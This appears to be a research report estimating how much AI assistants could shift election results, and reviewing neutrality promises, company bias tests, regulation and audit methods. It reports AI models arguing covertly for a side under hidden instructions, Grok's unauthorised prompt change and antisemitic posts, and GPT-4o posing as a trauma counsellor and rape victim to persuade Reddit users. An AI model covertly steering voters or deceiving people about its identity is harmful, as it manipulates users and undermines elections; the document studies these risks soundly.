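| Chatbots with an unintended lean towards Biden, 2024 | Paid to discuss the candidates | 100 points divided between the candidates | 1.5 to 2.3 points | Five exchanges | Medium: ordinary models, but an arranged topic |
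| Covert argument about universal basic income (UBI), 2026 | Raised a suitable subject themselves | Support for the policy, yes or no | 1 point (−1.6 to 3.7) | Eight weeks | High: everyday use |
| Open argument about UBI, 2026 | Paid to have the conversation | Support for the policy, yes or no | 21 points | One conversation | Medium: a real dialogue, but an arranged one |

Only the Facebook reminder experiment has a result from official voting records, and that result is about turnout. The experiment most like everyday use of an assistant measured opinion on a policy that was not on any participant's ballot. The largest effect comes from a conversation that researchers arranged, on a subject few people had firm views about.

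### Covert argument, open argument and a selective reminder

Suppose that 30% of the voters in a two-sided contest use the same assistant. That would put it between Gemini, which 24% of American adults told Pew they used in February 2026, and ChatGPT, at 44%. In an electorate of one million, 300,000 people use it. The calculations below also assume that:

- users respond like the participants in the experiments and vote as often as everyone else
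- a change in a survey answer becomes an equal change in votes
- the effect lasts until people vote
- no campaign, journalist or rival assistant responds

First, suppose the company secretly instructs the assistant to argue for one side whenever the subject comes up. Velez and colleagues found that such an instruction changed support for UBI by 1 percentage point. This is an assignment effect, so the only other number needed is reach:

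0.30 × 1 point = 0.3 points of vote share

About 3,000 people would switch, changing the margin by 0.6 points. The confidence interval runs from −0.5 to +1.1 points of vote share, so the instruction might have no effect, backfire slightly, or change the margin by more than 2 points.

Even the 0.6 points may be too high, because Velez and colleagues counted people with no opinion on UBI as voting against it. In a real referendum, some of them would leave the question blank, and persuading one of those people would add a vote for UBI without removing a vote against it.

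Now suppose the assistant argues openly, and 2% of all voters have such a conversation with it:

0.02 × 21 points = 0.42 points of vote share

The margin would change by 0.84 points. Two percent of voters is about one in 15 of the assistant's users, which is plausible. In Pew's October survey, about 3% of adults were using chatbots for election information and wanted suggestions on how to choose. About half of adults use chatbots, so an assistant with a reach of 30% would have roughly three-fifths of chatbot users, and about 2% of voters would be asking it how to choose. The calculation assumes that each of them gets a full, one-sided argument.

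Finally, the company could show a reminder to vote only to the half of its users who favour one side. If this worked as well as Facebook's reminder with friends' faces, it would raise turnout slightly:

0.30 × 0.5 × 0.39 points = about 0.06 points

Among a million eligible voters, that is 585 extra votes. If 600,000 people vote, the margin changes by about 0.1 points.

This assumes that the company guesses everyone's politics correctly. If one in five of the people it reminded supported the other side, the net gain would fall to about 350 votes. The real gain could be zero, because an assistant can't show people their friends' faces.

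### How well the assumptions hold

The 21 points are hard to apply to a presidential race. Most Americans already had an opinion of Donald Trump and Kamala Harris, and chatbots that campaigned for one of them changed ratings by only 2 or 3 points. David Rand, who helped run that experiment, told Scientific American that this was "not a huge effect", though larger than he would expect from video ads. If each rating point became a point of vote share, an assistant that openly campaigned to 2% of voters would change the result by about 0.05 points instead of 0.42.

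In the UBI experiment, the assistant also argued against each person's own view, so it had more people to win over than it would in a real campaign. If a company backed one side in an evenly divided electorate, half of its users would already agree, which would cut the 0.42 points to about 0.21. The assistant might also keep some supporters from changing their minds, but the experiment did not test this.

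The effect also depends on which side the assistant argues for. Open argument moved opponents of UBI less than average, so an open campaign for it might gain only about 0.13 points. Covert argument moved opponents more than average. A company secretly promoting UBI would have half as many people to persuade, but each would move about 1.7 times as far, so the original estimate of 0.3 points would hardly change. These comparisons are rough.

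Effects also fade, though how quickly depends on the measure. In the first survey experiment by Chen and colleagues, a chatbot raised support for giving undocumented immigrants cheaper college tuition by about 13 percentage points. Five weeks later, about 5 points of that increase remained, or roughly 40%. Measured by the average of three agreement scales, 57% of the effect remained. If 40% of the effect of open argument about UBI lasted until election day, the estimated 0.42 points would fall to 0.17. The estimate for covert argument already includes some fading, because it comes from the end of an eight-week experiment.

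Rival assistants could cancel part of the remaining effect. If a second assistant with a reach of 10% leaned just as strongly the other way, the net effect would fall by a third. This is realistic, since a Grok model and a GPT model chose opposite parties when researchers forced them to pick candidates in the midterms. Campaigns would also keep reaching the same voters with their own messages, though they could not reply directly to an argument made in a private conversation.

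Velez and colleagues add that the people who raise politics with a chatbot are probably the most politically engaged, and so the hardest to persuade.

In a presidential race, open argument by an assistant would shift vote share by less than 0.02 points, after adjusting only for the smaller effect in such races and for fading over a month. In Florida in 2000, a shift of that size would still have meant about 1,000 people switching sides, far more than the 269 needed to change the result.

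### A judicial race or ballot measure

NPR describes Adam Johnson, a graphic designer in West Virginia who spent hours going through the ballot with ChatGPT. He had it list every race, described his political principles and asked how the candidates compared. ChatGPT declined to tell him how to vote but offered to research the candidates using criteria he chose. When it found little about one Senate candidate's views on immigration, it did not assume she held her party's usual positions. In a judicial race, an assistant may find little about any of the candidates, so a political lean could affect which facts it selects and how it fills the gaps.

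Anthropic found requests for help deciding far more common in low-profile contests. Suppose that 10% of the assistant's users ask it about one such contest, which would be 3% of all voters. Without a lean they would split evenly, and with one they split 65 to 35:

0.30 × 0.10 × 15 points = 0.45 points of vote share

The margin would change by 0.9 points. Many voters skip these contests, which makes each switched vote count for more. If a third of the electorate left this one blank, the margin would change by about 1.35 points.

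The 15-point figure is in line with several experiments. PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters* reports that a chatbot arguing for the Massachusetts measure on psychedelic drugs raised support among sceptics by nearly 15 points. The UBI conversation had a larger effect, as did a single answer from the imitation voice assistant Dyslexa (about 22 points).

The 10% is a guess. The change in vote share would be 0.14 points if 3% of users asked and 1.35 points if 30% did. But there is less reason to reduce the effect for fading over time, because people may ask with the ballot in front of them. There is also no need to halve it for users who already agree, because the calculation starts from an even split.

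People might not mind being steered, either. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, the share of people who chose a sponsored book fell only from 61.2% to 55.5% when they were told that the chatbot would promote some books and those books were labelled as sponsored. That difference could be due to chance. When offered cash instead of their books, participants who had talked to a persuasive chatbot valued the books at least as highly as people who had chosen without persuasion. Voting for a judge has more serious consequences than choosing a book, but in both cases people may know too little about the alternatives to regret following a slanted recommendation.

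### The number that matters most

The calculation multiplies its inputs, so doubling any one of them doubles the result. The input with the widest plausible range therefore matters most. The table starts from the case of open argument about a policy, which gives 0.42 points, and changes one input at a time.

| Input | Low and high values | Resulting change in vote share, in points |
|---|---|---|
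| Share of users who have an open political argument with the assistant | 1% to 16% | 0.06 to 1.0 |
| Effect on each of them | 2.5 to 21 points | 0.05 to 0.42 |
| Reach | 6% to 44% of voters | 0.08 to 0.62 |
| Share of the effect left when people vote | 15% to 100% | 0.06 to 0.42 |
| Share of users who don't already agree | 50% to 100% | 0.21 to 0.42 |

Exposure, in the first row, has the widest range. The low value comes from a test in which Chen and colleagues ran ads on Meta's platforms offering people $1 to talk to a chatbot. Of the 8,253 people who saw the offer, 73 wrote at least two messages. The high value is the share of chatbot users who were using chatbots for election information, according to Pew's October figures. To reach that value, the assistant would have to argue with all of them.

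The effect on each person comes second, and it depends mainly on the contest. It is typically 2.5 points in a presidential race and 21 points on an unfamiliar policy. Reach also varies widely, from the share of American adults who use Claude to the share who use ChatGPT, but surveys measure it fairly well. The low estimate for the share of the effect that lasts comes from people questioned five to ten months after talking to an AI, so it would apply to a conversation in the spring but not to one in the last week of a campaign.

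With low exposure and the presidential effect, vote share changes by less than 0.01 points. With high exposure and the policy effect, it changes by 1 point, which changes the margin by 2 points. An assistant's influence could thus differ more than a hundredfold between contests, even if its reach stayed the same.

Exposure is also the input that a company can measure most easily and outsiders can hardly measure at all.

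### Why some researchers think the risk is overstated

Chen and colleagues treat exposure as the main obstacle. They compared what it costs a campaign to persuade voters through a chatbot and through ordinary advertising. In their survey experiments, a chatbot was about as persuasive as a video, which was a three-minute talk by a teacher in the first experiment and a real campaign ad lasting 30 to 60 seconds in the second. The comparison therefore depended on the cost of getting people to watch a video or start a conversation.

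An ordinary ad on Meta's platforms produced conversations at $3.68 each, including the cost of running the model. Offering participants $1 reduced the cost to $2.64, and recruiting them through a survey company reduced it to $2.39. If one conversation in 20 gained a vote, each vote cost between $48 and $74, compared with $100 for unskippable YouTube ads. But the survey company had only about 110,000 active American users, who would yield 5,500 votes. Showing the $1 offer to 130 million adults would yield about 57,000 votes.

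The chatbot appears cheaper than the video ads because Chen and colleagues reduced the video's effect to 1% of its size in the survey but did not reduce the chatbot's effect at all. If the video instead kept 14% of its effect, the experts' median estimate, the ads would cost about $7 a vote, far less than the chatbot. This strengthens the paper's conclusion that, in 2025, chatbots were not a substantially greater threat than the methods campaigns already used.

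Felix Simon, who studies AI and news at Oxford, also expects it to be hard to get people to accept the messages. Simon argues in *AI is persuasive, but that's not the real problem for democracy* that deeply held political views are hard to change, that people are sceptical of political messages, and that they will find reasons to discount what a chatbot tells them, as they do with politicians and news outlets they distrust. The finding that warnings of partisan bias made ChatGPT less persuasive supports the last point. Simon worries more that governments, parties and the news media will lose people's trust by using AI carelessly, and that people will come to think elections are unfair even if AI has had little effect on the elections.

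These arguments apply better to a presidential race than to a ballot measure on which many voters have no existing opinion. They also apply better to a campaign's chatbot than to a person's own assistant, which already has the user's attention.

The 2026 midterms showed little sign of mass persuasion by AI. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) reports that only 1.7% of the voters targeted by one campaign's chatbot replied to its text messages. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated ads, and Republicans accounted for about 90% of that. Tadepalli argues that effective AI persuasion should have produced a late swing to the Republicans. Instead, polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races.

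The reply rate is good evidence that campaigns struggle to start conversations. The polling argument is weaker, because a four-point error could easily hide a half-point effect in the other direction. The failure of AI-generated ads also reveals little about how an assistant affects people who ask it for advice. Tadepalli explicitly excludes a related danger, that an AI running a platform could manipulate what it recommends.

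In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, Linch (2026) also gives more weight to the apparent lack of real-world effects than to the experiments, and ranks AI between a typical person and a typical professional at persuasion in general. But Linch also cites evidence that experiments can underestimate AI. On OpenAI's test, based on a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds, GPT-4o's arguments ranked around the 78th percentile of human ones. When researchers in Zurich secretly posted the model's replies on the forum, it reached the 98th percentile. The model had posed as a trauma counsellor and a rape victim, among others, so the result shows how persuasive it could be under false identities.

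### What one provider could do that a campaign could not

The company behind a popular assistant does not have to pay for an audience. In the calculation by Chen and colleagues, nearly all the cost of a chatbot conversation was for recruiting the participant, and running the model cost about five cents. Under the same assumptions, a vote would cost about $1 if users started the conversations themselves. The main limits on the company's influence would then be how many users brought up politics and how many left because of the assistant's bias.

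People also return to an assistant for months and may come to trust it. Chen and colleagues judged the risk from single conversations to be low, but thought chatbots would very likely become more persuasive as users formed relationships with them. The field experiment supports this only weakly. Covert argument moved people who had trusted the platform beforehand by 0.060 standard deviations and those who had not by 0.021, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Effects were also larger among the heaviest early users. But the weekly surveys showed no clear growth in the effects over the eight weeks, and nobody has followed users for a year or more.

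Repeated conversations could move someone further than a single one, even if each effect fades. Suppose one conversation moves someone by 2 points and 40% of the effect remains after a month. If each new conversation had the same effect, monthly conversations would build up to a shift of about 3.3 points, because the latest effect would add to what remained of the earlier ones. But a second argument for the same side may well do less than the first, and no experiment has tested monthly conversations about one election.

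There is more reason for concern when an assistant leans the same way in every answer. Opposing campaigns partly cancel each other out in each race, but one assistant could push in the same direction in hundreds of races at once. Suppose the margins in 20 US House races are spread evenly between a 2-point win for one party and a 2-point win for the other. Shifting each margin by 0.84 points, the uncorrected result for open argument, would flip about four seats. The smaller effect found for presidential candidates would shift each margin by 0.1 points and flip half a seat on average, which could still matter if control of the House depended on a single seat.

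*Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade (2026)* predicts that most people will keep reading little political news, and that lasting changes in public opinion will remain hard to produce on a large scale. But it also warns that states controlling the development of AI could build their preferred narratives into it. If a government made every assistant lean the same way, voters could not get a different answer by switching to a rival, and no rival's opposing lean would offset the effect.

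## What companies and governments promise about neutrality

Anthropic and OpenAI promise that their assistants will not take sides in politics, and the US government demands something similar of the AI it buys. But "neutral" has several meanings, so a company can keep the promise in one sense and break it in another.

### Five meanings of "neutral"

Suppose a challenger for mayor claims that violent crime has doubled since the mayor took office, but police records show it rose by 4%. A voter asks an assistant about the claim.

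| Meaning of "neutral" | What the assistant would do | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing to advise | Decline to discuss the claim | People who have heard the claim may go on believing it |
| Equal treatment of mirrored requests | Write equally strong speeches for and against the mayor's record on crime | The speech against may need the false figure to be as strong |
| Balance of views | Give both candidates' accounts the same space | The reader may think the figure is in doubt |
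| Accuracy, whichever side it helps | Answer that crime rose by 4% | The answer hurts the challenger |
| Equal effect on users | Give an answer that helps neither candidate | The assistant may have to leave out the true figure |

Some of these are compatible. An assistant can report the 4% and still decline to say whom to vote for. Accuracy and equal effect are harder to combine. If 1,000 undecided voters read the accurate answer, perhaps 60 would move towards the mayor and 10 towards the challenger. The assistant could avoid that net gain of 50 only by withholding the figure or adding something that hurts the mayor.

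Treating both sides equally does not guarantee accuracy either. When Lin, Czarnek and colleagues told chatbots on both sides to be truthful, those arguing for right-leaning candidates still made more inaccurate claims than those arguing for left-leaning ones.

One way to handle these conflicts is to apply different standards to different kinds of questions. The evaluation in *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) has separate standards for factual questions, requests to argue a side, questions with a false premise or insulting wording, questions about what should happen, and open-ended questions. The voter's question about crime is factual, but "Why did the mayor let crime double?" has a false premise. Senior experts wrote the standards, which resemble the editorial rules of news organisations and government agencies. The best verdict an answer can get is "approximate neutrality", because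 no set of rules settles every case.

An assistant can also seem neutral by giving useless answers. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) gives two examples: a short encyclopedia-style answer with almost no content, and a long list of facts about both sides that ends by calling the issue a significant debate. The researchers therefore score answers for helpfulness as well as neutrality.

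### Whether an assistant can be neutral

Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, argue that no assistant can be fully neutral, because a moderate view is still a political position and staying silent helps whichever side is already stronger. Nobody can fully check for neutrality, because a developer's intentions are hidden and the consequences of an answer are uncertain. Models also learn from biased text and biased human ratings. Since their answers vary at random, a model that is neutral on average can still give one person a slanted answer.

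They also doubt that full neutrality is desirable. If one side of a dispute relies on worse information, a balanced answer may have to include falsehoods.

Fisher and colleagues take their reply from the philosopher Joseph Raz, who wrote that neutrality "can be a matter of degree". They list eight ways to approximate it, each with drawbacks. In a single answer, an assistant can refuse, give related information instead, present every reasonable view, or label its own bias. A refusal is easy to understand, but it could keep members of a minority from learning their rights. Presenting every view can overload the reader and make weak claims look respectable.

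Three other methods apply to a whole system. A company can give everyone the same answer, match the assistant to each user's politics, or publish a description of its bias. Matching would turn ChatGPT's small slant towards each user's own party into a deliberate policy. The slants might cancel out across an electorate, but each voter would still get one-sided advice.

The last method is to have many assistants with different political leanings. Their effects on an election would balance out only if the opposing assistants reached similar numbers of voters, and far more Americans use ChatGPT than Grok.

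*Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) proposes that the most neutral answer is the one that both sides approve of equally and as highly as possible, which researchers can test by asking people. An answer that both sides dislike would not qualify. The reasoning is that neutrality exists to keep the trust of both sides, as it does for a mediator. But in the example about crime, the challenger's supporters might dislike the accurate answer, and a vaguer one could get more equal approval.

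People's perceptions are still useful to companies. The political economist Andrew Hall and two co-authors found that users overwhelmingly saw some of the most popular models as left-leaning, according to an article from Stanford Graduate School of Business. A small change to the prompt made many models take a more neutral stance, which more users trusted. This shows how companies can gain users' trust, but in an earlier experiment about half the people who used deliberately biased chatbots did not recognise the bias.

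The arguments against full neutrality apply less strongly to narrower promises. A company can publish its system prompt, for example, even though its intentions may be impossible to prove.

### Anthropic's paired prompts

Anthropic mainly promises equal treatment. According to its *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), Claude should not volunteer political opinions, should use neutral terms where possible, and should be able to make the best case for most viewpoints when asked. The company rewards this behaviour in training and repeats the instructions in Claude's published system prompt.

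To test this, Anthropic gives a model two requests on the same topic from opposing sides, such as one for an essay supporting Democratic health policy and one for an essay supporting Republican health policy. The 2025 version had 1,350 pairs on 150 topics. Another AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, then graded the answers on three measures:

- even-handedness, which is whether both answers are equally helpful, detailed and well supported
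- opposing perspectives, which is whether an answer acknowledges the other side
- refusals, which count against the model.

In November 2025, Anthropic tested its own and other companies' models for even-handedness. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Meta's Llama 4 66%. The comparison was inexact because Anthropic ran Claude, Grok and Llama with their system prompts but ran GPT-5 and Gemini without one. In April 2026, Anthropic reported scores of 95% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 96% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

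A score of 95% means roughly that the grader found 95 of every 100 pairs even-handed. The score doesn't show whether the other five favoured one party, which matters more for an election than the score itself. In a set of 1,350 pairs, about 68 would fail, and the score would be the same whether all 68 favoured Democrats or half favoured each party.

The even-handedness score also doesn't measure balance within an answer. Claude Opus 4.1 acknowledged opposing views in 46% of its answers, more than any other model. Gemini scored highest but acknowledged opposing views less often than Llama 4, which scored lowest.

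The test also doesn't measure accuracy or the effect on voters, since two equally misleading essays could pass. It covers one short request at a time, mostly on American politics, and weights every topic equally. Many of these are requests to argue a side, whereas most voters who use Claude for elections want information.

A model can also do well on this test and still favour one party when it has to choose. Grok 4 scored 96%, yet a year later Grok 4.7 nearly always picked the Republican in Convovo's forced choices. These results do not contradict each other, because the two tests measure different things, the versions of Grok were different, and Convovo let Grok search the web.

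Using an AI as the grader raises another doubt. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed with GPT-5 on 92% of the even-handedness judgements it checked, while human graders in a similar test agreed with each other 85% of the time. But models can agree because they miss the same problems. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that when the two models disagreed, GPT-5 had sometimes passed a pair in which one answer sounded helpful and neutral but had not done what the user asked.

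The results may not hold in other languages. *Clash of Languages* (2026) applied Anthropic's grading method to several languages and found that a model's neutrality varied with the language of the prompt. The researchers also recorded whether a model hedged or refused more when arguing for a proposal or against it, which shows the direction of any bias, unlike a single score.

Anthropic's standards for political answers apply to its own apps. Businesses that build products on Claude can give it their own values and perspectives, within Anthropic's usage policy. So a voter could get slanted answers from a Claude-based chatbot on another company's website without Anthropic breaking its promise.

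### OpenAI's bias test and election policy

OpenAI promises that ChatGPT will be objective by default, "with the user in control". Someone who wants a one-sided argument can still ask for it. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes about 500 questions on 100 topics, each asked in five ways, from a charged liberal version to a charged conservative one. GPT-5 graded the answers from 0 (objective) to 1 (very biased) for five faults:

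- dismissing the user's view
- amplifying the user's slant
- expressing a political opinion as the model's own
- covering one side more than the other when the user had not asked for that
- refusing to discuss politics without a good reason.

The older models o3 and GPT-4o scored 0.138 and 0.107 for bias, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than earlier ones. Even the reference answers that OpenAI wrote as examples of objectivity did not score zero. Answers rarely showed bias when the question was neutral or mildly slanted, but showed moderate bias when it was emotionally charged. Charged liberal questions affected the answers more than charged conservative ones.

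OpenAI also applied the test to real conversations and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's responses, or 100,000 in every billion, showed signs of political bias. Most of the responses tested had nothing to do with politics, so the rate would be higher for political responses alone. If 0.5% of responses were political, about the share of Claude conversations that were mainly political in spring 2026, up to 2% of the political ones could have been biased.

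OpenAI left web search out of the test because separate systems find and select the sources. That is a large gap for elections because an assistant usually has to search for information about current candidates. In Convovo's test, Grok's lean seemed to come from its searches.

OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026), last updated two weeks before the midterms, covers political ads, campaign use and voting information as well as bias. The company banned political ads on its platform for that election cycle. It also banned customers from using its products for mass campaign messages for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure, though campaigns could use them for planning and everyday writing. ChatGPT gave voting information from Democracy Works, the nonprofit that also supplied Claude, and live vote counts from the Associated Press.

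Most of these rules restrict outsiders, and one Anthropic test also concerns them. The company gave Claude 300 harmful election requests and 300 legitimate ones, and found that its two models responded appropriately at least 99.8% of the time. The test measures how well Anthropic stops other people from misusing its assistant, not what the company itself might do. OpenAI comes closer to addressing its own conduct when it says ChatGPT is designed not to manipulate users or hide relevant facts to nudge them in a particular direction.

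### Google and xAI

Google and xAI had made fewer promises about elections. *How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms* (Bernard, 2026) compared the companies' policies in June. Google's election statement discussed official sources, watermarks for AI-generated images and rules against deception, but not political bias. Gemini and Google's AI Mode answered questions about elections, while ordinary Google searches still left out AI content in Bernard's quick test.

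Bernard also questioned why Anthropic and OpenAI count refusals as bias. An assistant that declines every question about candidates treats both sides alike, though it is unhelpful. But an assistant that will write a joke about one party's leader and not the other's is biased, and a test has to count refusals to detect that bias.

xAI had no clear election policy in June, and Bernard cites a report in the San Francisco Standard that Grok would readily endorse candidates. In October, the Grok app at first declined to choose when Convovo asked. xAI may have changed it in the meantime, or the two tests may have worded their questions differently.

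### An unauthorised change to Grok

The clearest known case of a political instruction in a popular assistant involves xAI's Grok. On 14 May 2025, someone changed the system prompt of the Grok account that replies to people on X. Grok then began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. The replies were public and plainly out of place, so users noticed within hours and posted screenshots.

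xAI said in a statement on X the next day that the change had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. It called the change unauthorised and said that whoever made it had bypassed the company's review process. xAI did not name the person. It promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, so that the public could review every change. It also promised extra checks to stop employees from changing the prompt without review, and a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

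xAI did publish the prompts, and they soon proved useful. In July 2025, Grok posted antisemitic messages and praised Hitler. Outsiders could see that xAI had recently added a line telling Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated, and that it later removed the line. But xAI blamed a code update that had fed Grok other, outdated instructions for 16 hours. A published prompt is therefore only a partial record if other parts of the system can add instructions.

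A more careful person would have been harder to catch. Velez and colleagues tested a covert instruction that made users only slightly more suspicious. The users' conversations were private, so nobody else could see a pattern.

### American rules

In July 2025, President Trump signed an executive order on the AI that federal agencies buy. Roytburg (2025) reports in *Anthropic says its latest model scores a 94% political ‘even-handedness’ rating* that the order bars agencies from buying systems that "sacrifice truthfulness and accuracy to ideological agendas". The order requires truthfulness and ideological neutrality, and developers may not deliberately build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

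In December 2025, the White House budget office issued guidance telling agencies to write these requirements into new contracts for language models and to update their purchasing policies by 11 March 2026. Vendors have to supply documents about their models and give users a way to report answers that break the rules.

The order covers only what agencies buy, not the version of ChatGPT or Claude that a voter uses at home. It could still affect that version, because a company may prefer to train one model for all its customers. The order also gives the government a say in what counts as ideological, and names diversity, equity and inclusion as an example. Many Americans would consider that choice partisan. Roytburg notes that the White House's AI adviser, David Sacks, had accused Anthropic of pushing liberal ideology, so a company that depends on federal contracts has a reason to lean towards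 the party in power.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI companies signed on 29 September 2026, does not appear to cover political neutrality. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of oversight: internal controls, a team that checks them, an outside auditor and an independent committee of the board. The controls cover models' capabilities and alignment, and the named risks include cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats. "Alignment" usually means that a model does what its developer intends. An auditor who checked only for that might not object to a political lean the company had chosen.

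The accord is voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding", and Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes it as formalising self-regulation, with only a vague reference to future laws. According to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, the companies have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December and have set January dates for control standards and board reviews. The companies could add political neutrality to those standards, but nothing in these reports suggests they plan to.

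### European rules

The European Union has no general rule that an assistant must be politically neutral, but three of its laws cover parts of the problem.

The Digital Services Act applies its strictest duties to platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. They must assess and reduce risks to elections and civic debate, pay for a yearly independent audit and give approved researchers access to data. These duties begin only after the European Commission has designated a service. X is a designated platform, so the duties cover Grok's replies on X. In January 2026, the Commission began investigating whether X had properly assessed the risks of adding Grok, after people used Grok to make sexualised images. OpenAI has reported about 120 million monthly EU users for ChatGPT's search feature, well over the threshold.

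The AI Act has banned some manipulative AI since February 2025, but only if it distorts people's decisions in a way likely to cause significant harm. It also classes systems intended to influence votes as high-risk, which brings duties such as documentation and human oversight. A general-purpose assistant would probably fall outside that category unless its provider meant it to influence votes. These duties were originally due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models already have separate duties, and the EU's code of practice for those models lists harmful manipulation of large populations among the risks they should assess.

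The EU's regulation on political advertising has applied since October 2025. It requires labels that show who paid for a political ad and restricts the use of personal data to target it. It also covers some messages that an organisation produces itself and designs to influence a vote. Secretly instructing an AI assistant to promote a candidate might therefore count as advertising, but an unintended political lean would not.

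### Campaign spending by AI companies

AI companies have an interest in who wins elections. Urfi (2026), citing a New York Times analysis from late September, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had spent $55.7 million on campaign ads and voter outreach in the 2026 races. As they competed to shape federal rules on AI, the companies backed candidates in both parties' primaries who agreed with their goals.

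This spending is legal and suggests what a company might gain by slanting its assistant, though it does not show that either company has done so. A company would probably be tempted to favour candidates who share its view of AI regulation, whichever party they belong to. In experiments, persuasion has worked best when people had no firm opinion and party labels offered little guidance, as is the case for many voters on AI regulation. A test that compares requests from Democrats and Republicans could miss this kind of slant, so companies should also test how their assistants answer questions about AI policy and about the candidates the companies fund.

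### Promises that the experiments support

A company can easily promise to show everyone the same election reminders, apart from local details such as polling places. Facebook's experiments suggest that a reminder can raise turnout slightly, and people who don't get one are unlikely to notice. The statements from Anthropic and OpenAI describe the voting information their assistants give, but don't promise to show it equally to users of all political views. Such a promise would rule out deliberately choosing which users see reminders, though it could still allow a randomized test of whether reminders work. It would not guarantee an equal effect on each party, since one may have more supporters among an assistant's users.

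Companies should also promise not to give their assistants undisclosed political instructions. The covert instruction about universal basic income had little effect, but a slant could matter more when voters ask an assistant directly about a judge or ballot measure. The promise should cover policies that affect the company as well as parties and candidates. It should also cover instructions meant to make an assistant neutral, because users may disagree about what neutral means.

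Disclosing bias is weak protection on its own. Warnings reduced the effect of biased rankings in Epstein's search experiments but did not remove it, and they made no clear difference in the experiment with sponsored books. A promise not to favour a side would therefore protect voters better than a promise to disclose the bias.

A public log of changes to the system prompt, with the date and time of each, would make these promises easier to check. Outsiders could see whether an instruction appeared just before an election and compare the assistant's answers before and after the change. xAI's experience shows that the log should cover every instruction that reaches the model, including those that other software adds. In October 2026, Convovo still found hidden text in each request to Grok.

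The log should also record when a company replaces the model. The GPT-4o update that made the model more persuasive would not have appeared in a log of prompts alone.

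## How outside audits can find a political lean

Anthropic and OpenAI test their own models for political bias, but they choose the questions, the grader and which results to publish. An outside audit is a systematic test of an assistant's answers by someone other than the company that runs it. Auditors can often find a lean without special access if they ask enough questions and compare the answers carefully. They have more trouble finding out what caused the lean or whether it changed any votes.

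### Designing the test

An audit should use questions that voters actually ask. Most people who use assistants for elections want information, so a test limited to questions about whom to vote for would miss most of their conversations. An audit should also match each question about one side with a similar question about the other, as in Anthropic's paired prompts, because a harsh answer about one candidate isn't evidence of a lean if the assistant is equally harsh about the rival.

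Auditors often send their questions through a company's API, which is cheap and lets them choose a particular version of the model. Voters use the consumer app, which can add a system prompt, memory and rules about when to refuse. OpenAI pointed to such differences when it objected to Convovo's forced-choice test. An auditor could ask every question through the API and a random sample of them through the app to check whether the results agree.

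As in the Princeton audit, the auditor should ask each question several times to see how much the answers vary by chance. The auditor can then change one detail about the user, such as their state, age or party, and see whether the answers change by more than that.

Invented users may have unrealistically consistent opinions. *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?* (2026) instead used a table of real survey respondents' views on taxes, immigration and climate policy. Researchers uploaded the table to Gemini and asked it to name one party for each person to vote for in Germany's 2025 election. This method covers combinations of views that an auditor might not think of, although few voters would ask for advice by uploading a table.

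People or AI models then score the answers without knowing which assistant, user or date each one came from. Repeating the test on a fixed schedule shows whether the answers change. The auditor should save every answer and every page the answers cite, because websites change and companies retire models.

### How many answers an audit needs

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether an update moved an assistant's answers towards one party. The auditor scores one set of answers from before the update and one from after it. If all the answers are independent, the number needed in each set is

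n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 16 / d²

Here d is the difference to detect, in standard deviations (SDs). The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance level, and the 0.84 to 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. The 2 accounts for chance error in both averages. To detect a difference of 0.1 SD, the auditor needs about 16/0.1² = 1,600 answers per set, or 3,200 in total.

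An auditor needs fewer answers if the same account answers the same question before and after the update, because much of what makes one answer differ from another affects both answers and cancels out. The auditor then needs about 16 × (1 − r) / d² pairs, where r is the correlation between the two answers in a pair. Detecting a shift of 0.1 SD takes about 800 pairs if the correlation is 0.5, and 320 if it is 0.8. Pairing is part of the reason the Princeton audit could detect a shift of 0.10 SD with only 160 people.

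Asking the same accounts more questions helps less than it seems to. Suppose 160 accounts give ten answers each, and 30% of the variation in scores comes from differences between accounts, for example because of what each assistant remembers about its user. The ten answers from one account then partly repeat the same information. The 1,600 answers are worth only

1,600 / (1 + 9 × 0.3) ≈ 430 independent ones

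Even thousands of answers per account would never give the auditor more information than about 530 independent answers. To learn more, the auditor would have to recruit more people. The auditor would also need more questions, since a thousand answers to one question reveal little about how the assistant would answer a different one.

### Voting advice in the Netherlands

The Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Le Chat, a French assistant, before the general election of 29 October 2025. Two established Dutch voting aids, StemWijzer and Kieskompas, ask voters for their opinions on about 30 statements and show which parties share them. According to its *Rapportage AI & Algoritmes Nederland* (2026), the authority used these statements to create voter profiles that matched each party's positions, then asked the chatbots for the three best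 parties for each profile. It created 200 profiles per party, according to *Fact check* (Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien, 2025).

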